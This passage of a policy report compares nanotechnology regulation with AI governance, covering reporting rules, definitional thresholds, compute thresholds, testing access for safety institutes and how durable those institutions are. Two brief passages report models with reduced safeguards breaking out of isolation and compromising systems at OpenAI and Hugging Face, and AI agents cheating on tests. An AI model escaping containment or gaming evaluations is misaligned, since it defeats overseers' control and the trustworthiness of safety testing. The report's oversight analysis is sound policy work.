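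EPA said in its interim report of January 2009 that it would consider compulsory reporting. It issued a rule eight years later, in January 2017, which took effect that August. Companies that had made or processed a nanoscale chemical in the previous three years had one year to report its identity, production volume, uses, likely exposure and any health data they already held. A company generally has to report a new nanoscale form of an existing chemical 135 days before making it. The rule exempts companies with annual sales below $11 million, including many of the start-ups that make unusual materials.

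Outsiders cannot easily tell how much information the American rule produced. Most companies had to report only once, many can claim confidentiality, and EPA publishes nothing comparable to the French register. Outsiders can therefore estimate the coverage of the failed voluntary scheme more easily than the coverage of the compulsory rule that replaced it.

### Rules through existing chemicals law

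The United States and the European Union adapted laws on chemicals, cosmetics and food to cover nanotechnology instead of writing a general nanotechnology safety law. This saved years of argument over a new statute and let regulators use existing inspectors and courts, but nobody had written those laws with particle size in mind.

The 1976 American law on industrial chemicals distinguishes substances by molecular identity. Titanium dioxide is therefore the same chemical whether its particles are 20 nanometres across or 300, and a company that had sold the coarse kind could start selling the fine kind without telling anyone. In October 2008, however, EPA announced that carbon nanotubes were distinct from graphite, so anyone planning to make a new kind had to notify the agency first.

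This old power over new chemicals did more than the voluntary scheme. Between January 2005 and the end of 2008, EPA reviewed more than fifty notices for nanoscale materials. It could make a company provide respirators and gloves, limit releases into the environment or carry out tests before it allowed production. The voluntary scheme had no such conditions. But whether a company faced these conditions depended on its product's molecular identity, which is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

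Europe's main chemicals law, REACH, took effect in 2007. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it and submit safety data. The European Commission maintained that these rules already covered nanomaterials, but a company could register a substance using tests on its coarser form and say little about its nanoscale form. An amendment adopted in December 2018 has, since January 2020, required companies to describe the size, shape and surface of each nanoscale form, or group of similar forms, and show that their safety data apply to it.

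In July 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new substances under European law. The main duties took this long to arrive after that recommendation.

| Duty | In force | Years after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| French register | January 2013 | 8½ |
| Labels on cosmetics sold in the EU that contain nanomaterials | July 2013 | 9 |
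| US reporting rule | August 2017 | 13 |
| Safety data on nanoscale forms under EU chemicals law | January 2020 | 15½ |

Some of the delay was reasonable, because toxicologists needed time to develop tests and regulators had to decide what to ask for. But governments didn't need toxicology tests to require companies to report what they made, and France's experience suggests that other governments could have introduced such a requirement by about 2010.

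The French register also helped the European Chemicals Agency. When the 2020 duty began, the agency could tell from the French and Belgian registers that it had received data on only a small fraction of the substances it expected. The EU's threshold is still one tonne, 10,000 times the French one, so a company can sell several hundred kilograms of a potent material each year without registering it with the EU.

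### What counts as a nanomaterial

A duty to report nanomaterials needs a definition that a laboratory can apply. The European Commission adopted one in October 2011 and revised it in June 2022. Broadly, a material counts if it consists of solid particles and at least half of them, by number, measure 1 to 100 nanometres in one or more dimensions. An earlier draft set the threshold at 1 per cent.

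Counting particles gives very different results from weighing them. Take a powder with 1 per cent of its mass in spheres 50 nanometres wide and 99 per cent in spheres 1,000 nanometres wide, all of the same density. A large sphere is 20 times as wide as a small one, so it weighs 20³, or 8,000, times as much. A gram of small spheres therefore contains 8,000 times as many particles as a gram of large ones. In 100 grams of the powder, the ratio of small to large particles is 8,000 to 99, and the small ones make up

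8,000 ÷ (8,000 + 99) = 98.8 per cent.

So a powder that is almost entirely coarse by weight is overwhelmingly nanomaterial by particle count. Measuring by surface area gives a third result, because a gram of the small spheres has 20 times the surface area of a gram of the large ones.

| Measure | Share of the powder in 50-nanometre particles |
|---|---|
| Mass | 1% |
| Surface area | 16.8% |
| Number | 98.8% |

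With these two sizes, the small particles would reach the European limit at about 0.0125 per cent of the mass. The American rule of 2017 instead leaves out materials with less than 1 per cent of their mass in particles of 1 to 100 nanometres. If the small spheres made up half a per cent of the powder's mass, they would still be 97.6 per cent of its particles. The powder would be a nanomaterial in Europe, but an American company would not have to report it.

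The best measure depends on what a regulator is worried about. Counting particles makes sense if each one that reaches a cell might do damage, and measuring surface area makes sense if the harm comes from chemical reactions on the particles' surfaces. Mass is the easiest to measure, and most workplace limits already use it. Counting is expensive because it usually requires an electron microscope. It is also difficult because small particles often clump together and look like large ones.

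None of these measures shows whether a material is harmful. Bosso asked whether regulators were trying to govern a material's composition, its properties or its function, and thought it might turn out to be function. Titanium dioxide, once a common white food colouring, was a borderline case. In 2021 the European Food Safety Authority reported that at most half of the colouring's particles were in the nanoscale range. The EU banned it from food the next year because the authority could not rule out damage to DNA, and that decision did not depend on whether it counted as a nanomaterial.

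### Thresholds for AI models

Regulators writing rules on AI face the same choice of what to measure. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that could cause "systemic risk", meaning serious harm on a large scale. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

A common estimate is six operations for each parameter, or adjustable number in the model, multiplied by each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. In 2024 Meta released two models that it had trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The estimate for the one with 70 billion parameters is

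6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴,

which is under the threshold. The one with 405 billion parameters comes to about 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is over it.

Training operations are a useful measure because a developer can estimate them before training starts and so knows early whether the duties will apply. But, like the number of small particles, they measure danger only indirectly. As training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from fewer operations. They can also train a small model on a large one's answers, or let a model reason for longer after training, which adds ability but no training operations. The AI Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission add a model below the threshold to the group and letting a developer argue that a model above it doesn't belong there.

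California uses the same measure but sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times higher, and reserves the heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The US government instead tests how well a model can carry out cyber-attacks, and keeps its threshold secret. This test is a better guide to danger than counting operations, but officials can't run it until they have the model, and outsiders can't check whether they apply the threshold fairly.

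### How institutes get models to test

AISI tests new models only if companies agree, and the interruption in autumn 2026 showed that a third party can prevent that testing. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked the companies to withhold these models from AISI, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. The stated reason for the request, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), was to make sure American systems were secure before partners saw the models.

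The Straits Times reported in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) that the White House had dropped the request by 11 October. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days matches the time between the first press report and the report of the reversal, so the real interruption may have been longer. The interruption did more harm than its length suggests because the public already had the new models. AISI could still look for flaws in them, but its findings could no longer delay their release.

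A British law might not have prevented this. Parliament could pass a law to fine any company that sold a model in Britain without letting AISI test it, but the company would then have had to choose which government to offend, the British or the American. The law would at least have given it a reason to turn down the White House's request.

#### The American order

The US government's own access to models is based on Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days. NIST, which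 houses the American AI institute, has only a consulting role.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run power grids or banks, though several press and legal summaries describe them as a period before public release. These partners may get a model well before the public does. The White House had first considered 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's summary, and had postponed the signing over fears that the order would hurt American competitiveness. The order also rules out using this section to create compulsory licensing.

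Agencies finished the framework by their August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). But outsiders can't tell what it covers. The NSA's deputy director did not say which companies take part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The Federation of American Scientists (2026), in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, criticises the order for letting the NSA both set the standard and apply it, and for giving no criteria for choosing trusted partners. It proposes that independent research centres check the tests and that NIST publish the criteria. Both changes are sensible, and neither would require revealing the classified questions.

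Submitting a model for testing was voluntary on paper, but companies may not have felt free to refuse. In June Anthropic took two new models offline within days of announcing them, to comply with a government directive that barred foreigners from using them. Two weeks later the administration let it offer one of them to a small group of security specialists. The same day OpenAI, at the administration's request, limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the government had approved. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, quotes OpenAI as saying that this should not become "the long-term default". A company that had just watched officials restrict a rival's product had good reason to cooperate with testing.

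Incident reporting is in a similar position. The president's AI task force has told developers to report incidents, and one of its leaders, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system for early warnings of breaches and hacks. But the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to Stan, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that did not report an incident.

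#### European and Californian duties

Since August 2025 companies that release new general-purpose models in the EU have had to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on their models and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must also do the following:

- notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will
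- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the risks
- report serious incidents without undue delay
- protect the model against theft and tampering

Developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. The code sets time limits for first reports of incidents, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

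The Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. It can demand documents. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can demand access to the model and appoint independent experts to examine it. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines go up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers that released models before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

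These powers are far stronger than AISI's, but they are meant for investigating particular concerns, and developers do not need the Commission's approval before a release. AISI has often seen models earlier than the Commission could demand them. The Commission has had these powers for four months, so it is too soon to judge how well it will use them.

California also has a compulsory scheme. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. It doesn't give the state a right to test models. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. That seems likely, because a company that has to write a safety plan for California has little reason to write a different one for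 anywhere else.

### Voluntary access or compulsion

In nanotechnology, voluntary schemes were not clearly quicker than mandatory ones, though people often defend them on that ground. EPA took 31 months from its first public meeting to the launch of its voluntary scheme. France took 30 months from passing its law to opening its mandatory register, though French politicians had debated the idea before that. AISI is a better example of a voluntary approach moving quickly, because it published its first test results in May 2024, six months after its founding, when a bill would probably still have been in draft.

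Trust is a stronger argument, because engineers will describe a model's weaknesses more freely if nothing they say can lead to a fine. Under EPA's scheme, by contrast, the submissions helped the agency find several companies that should have filed legal notices for their nanotubes and similar materials. That was good for the public, but another company's lawyer might well have concluded that it was safer not to take part.

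Voluntary arrangements can also give testers deeper access than legal requirements do. To find out what a model could do in the wrong hands, testers may need a version without its usual safeguards, a lot of computing time and help from the people who built it. A law can make a company grant access but can't make its staff helpful, as the poor quality of many French declarations suggests. However, only four companies joined the in-depth part of EPA's voluntary scheme. AISI has had more success because AI companies get benefits from taking part, such as free expert testing and a reputation for caution.

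The main argument for requiring companies to report safety data is that those with alarming test results have the most reason to withhold them, so a voluntary scheme can make an industry look safer than it is. Voluntary schemes also put careful companies, which spend time and money on reporting while their rivals do not, at a disadvantage. A company or a foreign government can also end voluntary access at any time, as AISI found in September.

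Some developers now want legal requirements. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to enact safety and security requirements and to strengthen the public bodies that test models before release. The request is partly self-interested, because a large company can afford to comply more easily than a small competitor. It still weakens the claim that legal duties would drive companies away. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would make testing compulsory.

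Voluntary schemes have an advantage with AI that they lacked with nanotechnology, because EPA had to find hundreds of manufacturers, whereas only a handful of well-known companies build frontier models. If one of them refuses to take part, officials can name it. But officials don't know which models these companies use internally, and those can cause harm too. OpenAI says that during its own cybersecurity tests, models with reduced safeguards broke out of their isolation and compromised parts of its research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A scheme that covers only models being prepared for release could miss such an event.

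The best arrangement is probably a short list of legal duties plus voluntary cooperation. Developers would have to tell the government when they have trained a model above a set threshold, even if they don't plan to release it, report serious incidents within days, and let a public body test a model before release. Other cooperation, such as help from engineers or access to unfinished versions, would stay voluntary because it is hard to compel by law. The duties would add little burden for careful companies, since they already do most of what would be required. Testers with legal powers might lose some of the companies' trust, but a right to basic access is much less threatening than a power to fine, which could stay with another agency.

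### Signs that a voluntary scheme is failing

A government that starts with a voluntary scheme should publish a target for coverage and a date on which compulsory reporting will begin if companies miss the target. Without these, officials can always ask for another year. Before that date, officials should worry if they see the following signs.

- Officials can't say how many companies or models the scheme ought to cover. If they have no total to compare with, they can't tell a good response from a poor one.
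- New submissions dry up once the launch publicity fades, while officials keep predicting that more are on the way.
- Companies answer the easy questions and skip the ones about harm. Officials should count answers to each question separately, because a total number of submissions hides this.
- Companies report mainly experimental work, and their best-selling products are missing. For AI, the equivalent would be a developer that submits minor updates but not its most capable model.
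- A company declines to take part and nothing happens, not even a public statement that it declined.
- Access arrives too late to affect a decision. An institute should record how many days it had with each model before release and whether the company changed anything as a result.
- Somebody outside the scheme can suspend it with a phone call.
- Officials judge the scheme by their own activity, such as meetings held and letters sent, or by how much they have learned, instead of by what is still missing.

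## Giving a safety body independence and a lasting mandate

Testing agreements and reporting rules need people to run them for years after public interest has faded. The American nanotechnology programme has now lasted 26 budget years, but the safety and social research attached to it has been much less durable.

### What is left of the nanotechnology institutions

| Institution | Started | Position in 2025–2026 | Money |
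|---|---|---|---|
| National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) | 2000 | Active | $2.12 billion in 2025; the White House requested $1.45 billion for 2026 |
| NNI coordination office | 2001 | Active | Contributions from member agencies |
| Outside review of the NNI | 2003 | Latest report in 2025 | The coordination office and the National Science Foundation sponsored the latest one |
| Two social-research centres | 2005 | Closed around 2016 | About $2.2 million a year in their first five years |
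| OECD working party on nanomaterials | 2006 | Active | Governments pay for their own testing |
| EU observatory for nanomaterials | 2017 | Active | The European Commission pays the chemicals agency to run it |

The NNI involves 20 federal departments, agencies and commissions, according to the National Science and Technology Council. The 2026 budget request would change how funding is divided among them. NNI funding for the National Science Foundation, which led the early programme and paid for the social-research centres, would fall from $404 million to $131 million. Funding for the Department of War, as the Pentagon is now called, would rise from $361 million to $394 million, increasing its share of the total from 17 to 27 per cent.

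The outside review has lasted too, but it has become narrower. The U.S. Code's *Nanotechnology Research and Development* (2018) lists 13 things for reviewers to evaluate, including whether the programme has adequately considered ethical and environmental concerns. Congress changed the interval between reviews from three years to four in 2017. The National Academies' *Quadrennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative (2025)* (2025) acknowledges that recent reviews have each covered only part of the programme. The 2016 review concentrated on commercialisation, the 2020 review on foreign competition and the 2025 review on shared laboratories and instruments. None of the 2025 committee's three tasks was about hazards.

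The law requires reviewers to judge the coordination office's performance, but the office itself arranges the review, and the National Academies list it as a sponsor of the latest one. A sponsor that helps set the questions can keep an awkward subject out of a review without interfering with the answers, though this arrangement doesn't make the committee's findings wrong.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, set up its Working Party on Manufactured Nanomaterials in 2006. Member governments divided up the testing of 13 common materials and used the results to adapt the OECD's standard safety tests. Under a binding OECD decision of 1981, members accept each other's safety data if the laboratory followed those tests, so a company need not repeat an animal study in every country. Companies and regulators therefore have a practical reason to keep the group going. A separate OECD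 group on nanotechnology policy merged with its biotechnology counterpart in 2015 to form a group called "Biotechnology, Nanotechnology and Converging Technologies", which kept the convergence label in use in at least one official body.

The European observatory opened in June 2017, after the Commission decided against an EU-wide version of the French register. It collects information from existing registers and safety files, commissions studies and explains the subject to the public. It can't require companies to report anything, so it is a poor substitute for a register, as campaigners who wanted one said, although it does make scattered official data much easier to find.

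### Why the NNI outlived its authorisation

The nanotechnology Act's authorisations, which set funding levels but provided no money, ended with fiscal year 2008. By the end of 2014, members of three Congresses had introduced bills to renew them, but none had become law, according to the Congressional Research Service. Spending still rose to $1.9 billion in 2010, then fell to about $1.5 billion in 2015 and rose to $2.2 billion by 2024.

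The National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) survived the expiry of its authorisations mainly because agencies pay for the work from their own budgets. The Pentagon and the National Institutes of Health accounted for 53 per cent of the NNI total in 2025, and the expiry made no difference to them because the authorisations had never covered them. Agencies can also raise the total by counting more spending towards it. The 2022 figure of $2.52 billion, reproduced by the National Academies, includes $350 million in supplemental money from an authority that buys vaccines and other emergency medical supplies. The NNI's survival is therefore partly a matter of accounting, since much of this research would have continued under another heading.

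The Act better explains why the coordination office survived. According to the National Nanotechnology Coordination Office, eight agencies created it in 2001 through a memorandum of understanding. They could have let it lapse, but the Act made the office a legal requirement with no end date. The Act also exempted the programme's advisory panel from the rule that closes federal advisory committees after two years unless somebody renews them.

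That panel, the president's council of science advisers, later argued that nanotechnology was now well established and that Congress should end the Act or substantially revise it (PCAST, 2023). The 2025 review committee replied that ending it would be a mistake. It wanted Congress to renew the programme within two years as the "National Nanotechnology Infrastructure", which would keep the initials. In April 2026 the government was still considering this.

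The council's case is reasonable for research, because chip makers no longer need a federal initiative to interest them in the nanoscale. The committee's best argument is that no single agency can plan the expensive instruments that many fields share, though several committee members work in fields that use those instruments. Neither argument addresses the duty to study environmental and social concerns, which is in the same Act, so Congress could abolish that duty while winding down a programme that had succeeded.

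Industry's role is harder to establish. The National Academies' *Securing U.S. Nanotechnology Leadership Through Renewed and Expanded Infrastructure* compares about $40 billion of NNI investment from 2002 to 2022 with nearly $1 trillion in revenue at nanotechnology companies. This shows that many firms had an interest in the field, but not that they saved the programme. Some firms had complained that the programme funded too much basic research. Universities may have been more dependable supporters, since the main shared facilities are spread over 18 states. But these supporters together failed to get the authorisations renewed, and they had little reason to defend research on hazards.

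The social-research centres had none of these protections. A single agency funded them through fixed-term grants, and no company or regulator needed their results to do its work. They closed even though the Act called for a "preparedness" centre.

### The closing of the Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give its members independent advice on technology. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, sat on its board, which appointed the director for a six-year term. Over 23 years the office produced about 750 reports on subjects from acid rain to missile defence, including one on miniaturisation in 1991.

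In 1995 the new Republican majority in Congress wanted to cut Congress's own spending before cutting spending elsewhere. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, cost about $22 million a year. Its critics said that it worked too slowly and duplicated what other bodies could do. Some of its defenders suspected that Republicans also resented its sceptical reports on President Reagan's missile defence plans. Congress ended its funding, and the office closed that September.

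The Office of Technology Assessment closed even though Congress never repealed the law that created it. Like the statute behind the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), that law had no end date. The clearest difference between the two is their funding. Congress could close the office by removing one line from one bill, but to end the NNI it would have to find and cut nanoscale research in the budgets of a dozen agencies, each with its own defenders.

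The NNI and the assessment office differed in more than money. The NNI gives grants, while the assessment office gave advice that was sometimes unwelcome. Its reports usually took more than a year, and many of the new members of Congress had never used them. Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most, but an AI safety institute resembles the assessment office in nearly all these respects.

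Eight years after the closure, Congress wanted to know whether molecular manufacturing was feasible but no longer had its own office to ask. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, set up a larger science and technology team that does some of the old office's work.

### One office for promotion and hazards

The NNI's coordination office has two duties that can conflict. It must by law promote "early application" of nanotechnology in government and industry, and it also supports the working group that coordinates research on hazards. Critics who wanted to separate these duties had a precedent in the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974.

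Officials defend keeping safety work inside the NNI by noting that the initiative regulates nobody. They add that it includes both the agencies that make rules and those that fund research, so warnings can reach scientists early, while a separate safety office might hear about new materials late. The National Science and Technology Council still makes a version of this argument, crediting coordination with "streamlining" the adoption of new technologies. That word supports the critics, because it presents safety work as a way to help adoption.

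The spending figures partly support both sides. Funding for hazard research roughly tripled between 2005 and 2013, so the shared arrangement didn't stop it from growing while Congress and the press were paying attention. By 2025, counted slightly differently, it had fallen by more than half, although the NNI as a whole had grown. Nobody in the initiative had both the responsibility and the power to defend this money.

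The US AI centre has a similar mix of duties, since it both tests models and resists foreign regulation. These duties would conflict if a test result gave a European regulator grounds for restricting an American model.

### CAISSI and the White House

CAISSI's $10 million a year looks small even compared with the Office of Technology Assessment's last full budget, worth more than $45 million in today's dollars. That office only wrote reports, whereas testing frontier models also requires computing power and engineers whom AI companies would gladly hire.

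CAISSI's leadership has been unstable. According to ABC News, the centre hired a director in April 2026, but he was fired within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and other staff have also left. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. By then OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

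The centre's informal reporting to a White House office has divided opinion. Critics told ABC News they feared political appointees would influence judgements on matters such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons, or tone down findings to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan experts to do this work. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

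The history of nanotechnology gives some support to the second view. Lane and Kalil got the NNI its first large budget because they worked in the White House, and the National Nanotechnology Coordination Office states that its director reports to a White House official. AISI has also gained from being close to power. Its November 2026 warning got wide attention when a prime minister read from it.

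But the NNI needed a patron who could find money for laboratories, whereas a testing body also needs outsiders to believe its results. If officials can ask for changes informally, outsiders can't tell whether they did. The promised benefits have also been slow to come. About seven months after White House officials began helping to manage the centre, it had neither more money nor a permanent director.

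Publishing results may matter more than distance from politicians. ABC News compares CAISSI with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls and shares the results with the public. That agency is part of a department run by a cabinet member, but its ratings are still useful because it publishes them for competing cars under known procedures, and a manufacturer or journalist would notice if one went missing. CAISSI's reports on its non-secret testing could work the same way.

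### The bills to put the centre into law

In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for Jay Obernolte's bill. The bill would rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name, and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call reports that Obernolte thought this "insufficient" for the centre's duties. He proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher sum and promised to settle it later.

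Over six years the two figures come to $120 million and $600 million. Either would only be an authorisation, and the NNI's history shows that an authorisation may have little to do with actual spending. Nanotechnology agencies could carry on after their authorisation ended because they had large budgets of their own. CAISSI depends on one small allocation inside one agency, so the committees that decide spending each year could leave it with too little money, whatever the authorising law allowed. The bill would still be worth having, because a commerce secretary could no longer abolish the centre with a memo.

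Obernolte is also leading a draft bill with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would give the centre a legal basis, add safety provisions for frontier models and limit many state AI laws. A large package can attract votes that a small bill would not. But this one ties a proposal that passed without opposition to one of the most disputed questions in AI policy, whether Congress should override state laws.

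Neither route looked quick. In mid-September, St. George (2026) reported in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* that no vote on AI regulation was expected soon. The present Congress ends in early January 2027. Any bill not enacted by then lapses, and its sponsors must start again.

### AISI's legal position and the international network

AISI has far more money than CAISSI but no firmer legal basis. Ministers created it without an Act of Parliament and moved it to the Cabinet Office in the same way. This let it start work quickly, but it also means a later government could close it quickly. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that planned legislation would make AISI a separate body at arm's length from ministers, but two years later it was still part of a ministry.

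In 2011, British ministers abolished a similar body, the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, as part of a wider cut in public bodies. The commission was an independent panel that had existed since 1970 without a statute. In a 2008 study of nanomaterials, it had criticised gaps in testing and regulation.

The Office for Budget Responsibility, which forecasts the public finances, is a better model for AISI. Ministers set it up informally in 2010, and Parliament established it in law the next year. The law gives it a right to government information and complete discretion over how it does its work. A Commons committee must consent before the chancellor can appoint or dismiss its chair. AISI would need different rules for secrets about weapons and hacking, but most of these arrangements would transfer easily.

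The institutes' international network is looser still, with no treaty or pooled budget. Nine countries and the European Union launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 the members removed "safety" from its name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Members have run joint tests to learn how much results depend on each laboratory's test setup. Although Britain and the United States both belong to the network, the White House asked companies in September 2026 to withhold models from AISI.

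The OECD working party's example suggests that the network could become harder to abandon if members agreed to accept each other's tests. A developer that had cooperated fully with one institute would not have to repeat the work for nine others, so companies would have a reason to want the network to continue. The members would first have to agree on methods, which took the OECD group years even for particles that did not change during study.

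### A checklist for durability

| Test | A strong answer | NNI coordination office | CAISSI | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A law sets out the body and its duties, with no end date | Yes, since 2003 | No | No |
| Budget line | Several years' money, preferably from more than one source | Contributions from many agencies | $10 million a year through one agency | Money from its parent ministry |
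| Appointment rules | A fixed term, and dismissal only for stated reasons | A director on loan from an agency | No fixed term; one director lasted days | No fixed term in law |
| Right to publish | The body decides, and withholds only sensitive details | The law requires an annual report on the NNI | Publication has stopped | Publishes often, without legal protection |
| Outside review | Reviewers choose their own questions and don't depend on the body for money | Every four years, partly at the office's expense | None required by law | None required by law, though Commons committees can investigate |

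The Office of Technology Assessment would have done well on the first, third and fourth tests, but it still closed. A designer should therefore give particular attention to the budget. Money from several departments is harder to cut all at once, but each contributor may expect some influence. Fees from AI companies are another possible source. In the United States, drug companies pay much of the cost of reviewing new medicines, under an arrangement that has lasted since 1992. Critics say it makes the regulator too eager to please the companies. A legislature could reduce that risk by fixing the fees in law, so that no company could bargain over them.

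The right to publish is the easiest of the five to provide, and it would help with the rest. People who rely on a body's reports will complain if somebody tries to close it, and too few members of Congress complained in 1995. For CAISSI, one clause in Obernolte's bill would be enough. It could require the centre to publish a summary of each evaluation within 90 days of a model's release, and to say when it had left something out for security reasons.

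## Deciding which lessons carry over to AI

People who give advice on governing AI usually borrow from an older technology. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which dates from 1957, was a useful precedent. The debate has drawn on "a dazzling range" of such comparisons, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*

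*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws on the histories of oil and tobacco companies that misrepresented critical data while governments were deciding what to do about them. It defends case comparison as a common method in fields such as economics and public health, but adds that the comparison is not meant to suggest AI companies have the same motives. This caveat matters because tobacco companies hid their data to avoid losing customers. If AI companies have no such motive, the tobacco case is a poor argument for making them disclose their data, and supporters of disclosure need another one.

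### Looking for the cause

A historical lesson is a claim that some action led to some result. Anyone who wants to apply one to AI should first state the action and the result in a single sentence, then identify what caused the result in the original case and check whether the same cause is at work in AI. This matters much more than whether the technologies are similar overall. For example, a company may have the same reason to withhold information about nanotubes as about language models, even though the two have almost nothing in common.

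Identifying the cause of an outcome is usually the hardest part, because most histories contain several possible causes. It helps to check whether any change in the supposed cause was followed by a change in the outcome, and whether other cases with the same cause turned out similarly.

The best-known comparison of nanotechnology with AI is an October 2023 article in The Conversation, in which Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley of Arizona State University called nanotechnology the AI of its time. They recalled the fears about jobs and grey goo, the campaigns by groups such as Friends of the Earth, and a bombing campaign against researchers. In their account, nanotechnology thrived partly because the NNI and others brought in educators, activists and other outsiders. With AI, they wrote, the White House had mostly consulted company heads and the Senate had mostly heard from technical experts.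 Maynard later listed the elements of the nanotechnology approach as anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness, according to ASU News' *Professor argues for risk-innovation framework in responsible AI advancement* (2024).

Their lesson is that a technology will do better if its developers consult widely and early. There is little evidence that consultation is why nanotechnology did well. The essay *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* suggests another explanation, that companies stopped using the word "nanotechnology". They sold quantum dots as better television screens, and most people who had an mRNA vaccine never heard that fatty nanoparticles carried it into their cells. If few people objected because few knew they were using nanotechnology, consultation had little to do with it. Maynard also helped to run the federal working group on nanotechnology's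 hazards, so he was judging work he had taken part in. In 2009 he had been much more critical of the American safety research.

Even if the rival explanation is right, AI companies can't expect the public to overlook what they are selling. People talk to chatbots directly, and the essay points out that the field's boldest claim has been in its name, "artificial intelligence", since the 1950s. Maynard and Dudley's advice may therefore be good for AI even though the nanotechnology case doesn't show that it works.

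### Nanotechnology and AI compared

| Point | Nanotechnology | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Does the feared technology exist? | No. Nobody has built an assembler | Partly. Capable systems exist, but none that has permanently escaped human control |
| Who pays? | Mainly governments at first, including about $45 billion through the NNI since 2001 | Mainly companies. Four American firms made more than $300 billion of capital investments in 2025, much of it for AI |
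| Who gives the warnings? | Drexler, Bill Joy and campaign groups | Independent researchers, but also company heads and staff |
| How many developers are there? | Hundreds. More than 600 organisations declared materials in the French register's first year | A handful at the frontier |
| How fast does it move? | Over decades. IBM researchers arranged 35 atoms in 1989, and useful products from placing single atoms are still rare | Over months. Open models match closed ones after about four to eight months |
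| Has it done harm? | Assemblers, no. Nanoparticles, possibly, in a few disputed cases | Yes, including the break-in at Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests |

AI agents sometimes cheat on tests, a problem toxicologists never had with nanotubes, which don't act differently during an experiment. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) makes the broader point that policies built on comparisons with ordinary tools fail because AI systems also act in ways that nobody can fully predict or trace to one person. Nanotechnology's lessons about laboratory methods therefore need more care than its lessons about dealing with companies, since AI companies, like nanotechnology companies, are made up of people with budgets and lawyers.

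When public agencies paid for most of the early research in nanotechnology, they could have redirected a good part of it by changing their calls for proposals. A grant programme has far less influence over the direction of AI, because four companies now invest more than six times as much in one year as the NNI has spent in a quarter of a century. Private investors may also be less patient. The same essay argues that slow public funding let nanotechnology outlast its hype, while a loss of faith in AI would bring "a violent repricing event". Safety research that depends on company donations, as part of AISI's Alignment Project does, could then lose that funding.

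Warnings from insiders have changed the politics of AI safety. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy plausibly attributes molecular nanotechnology's poor relations with chemists to supporters who took their ideas to the public before doing much technical work and disparaged scientists in neighboring fields. Some AI safety advocates have done both. But many of the people now giving warnings built the technology themselves, so it is hard to dismiss them as outsiders who don't understand it. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for the right to raise concerns publicly. Company leaders' warnings are harder to interpret, because calling a product dangerous also makes it sound powerful.

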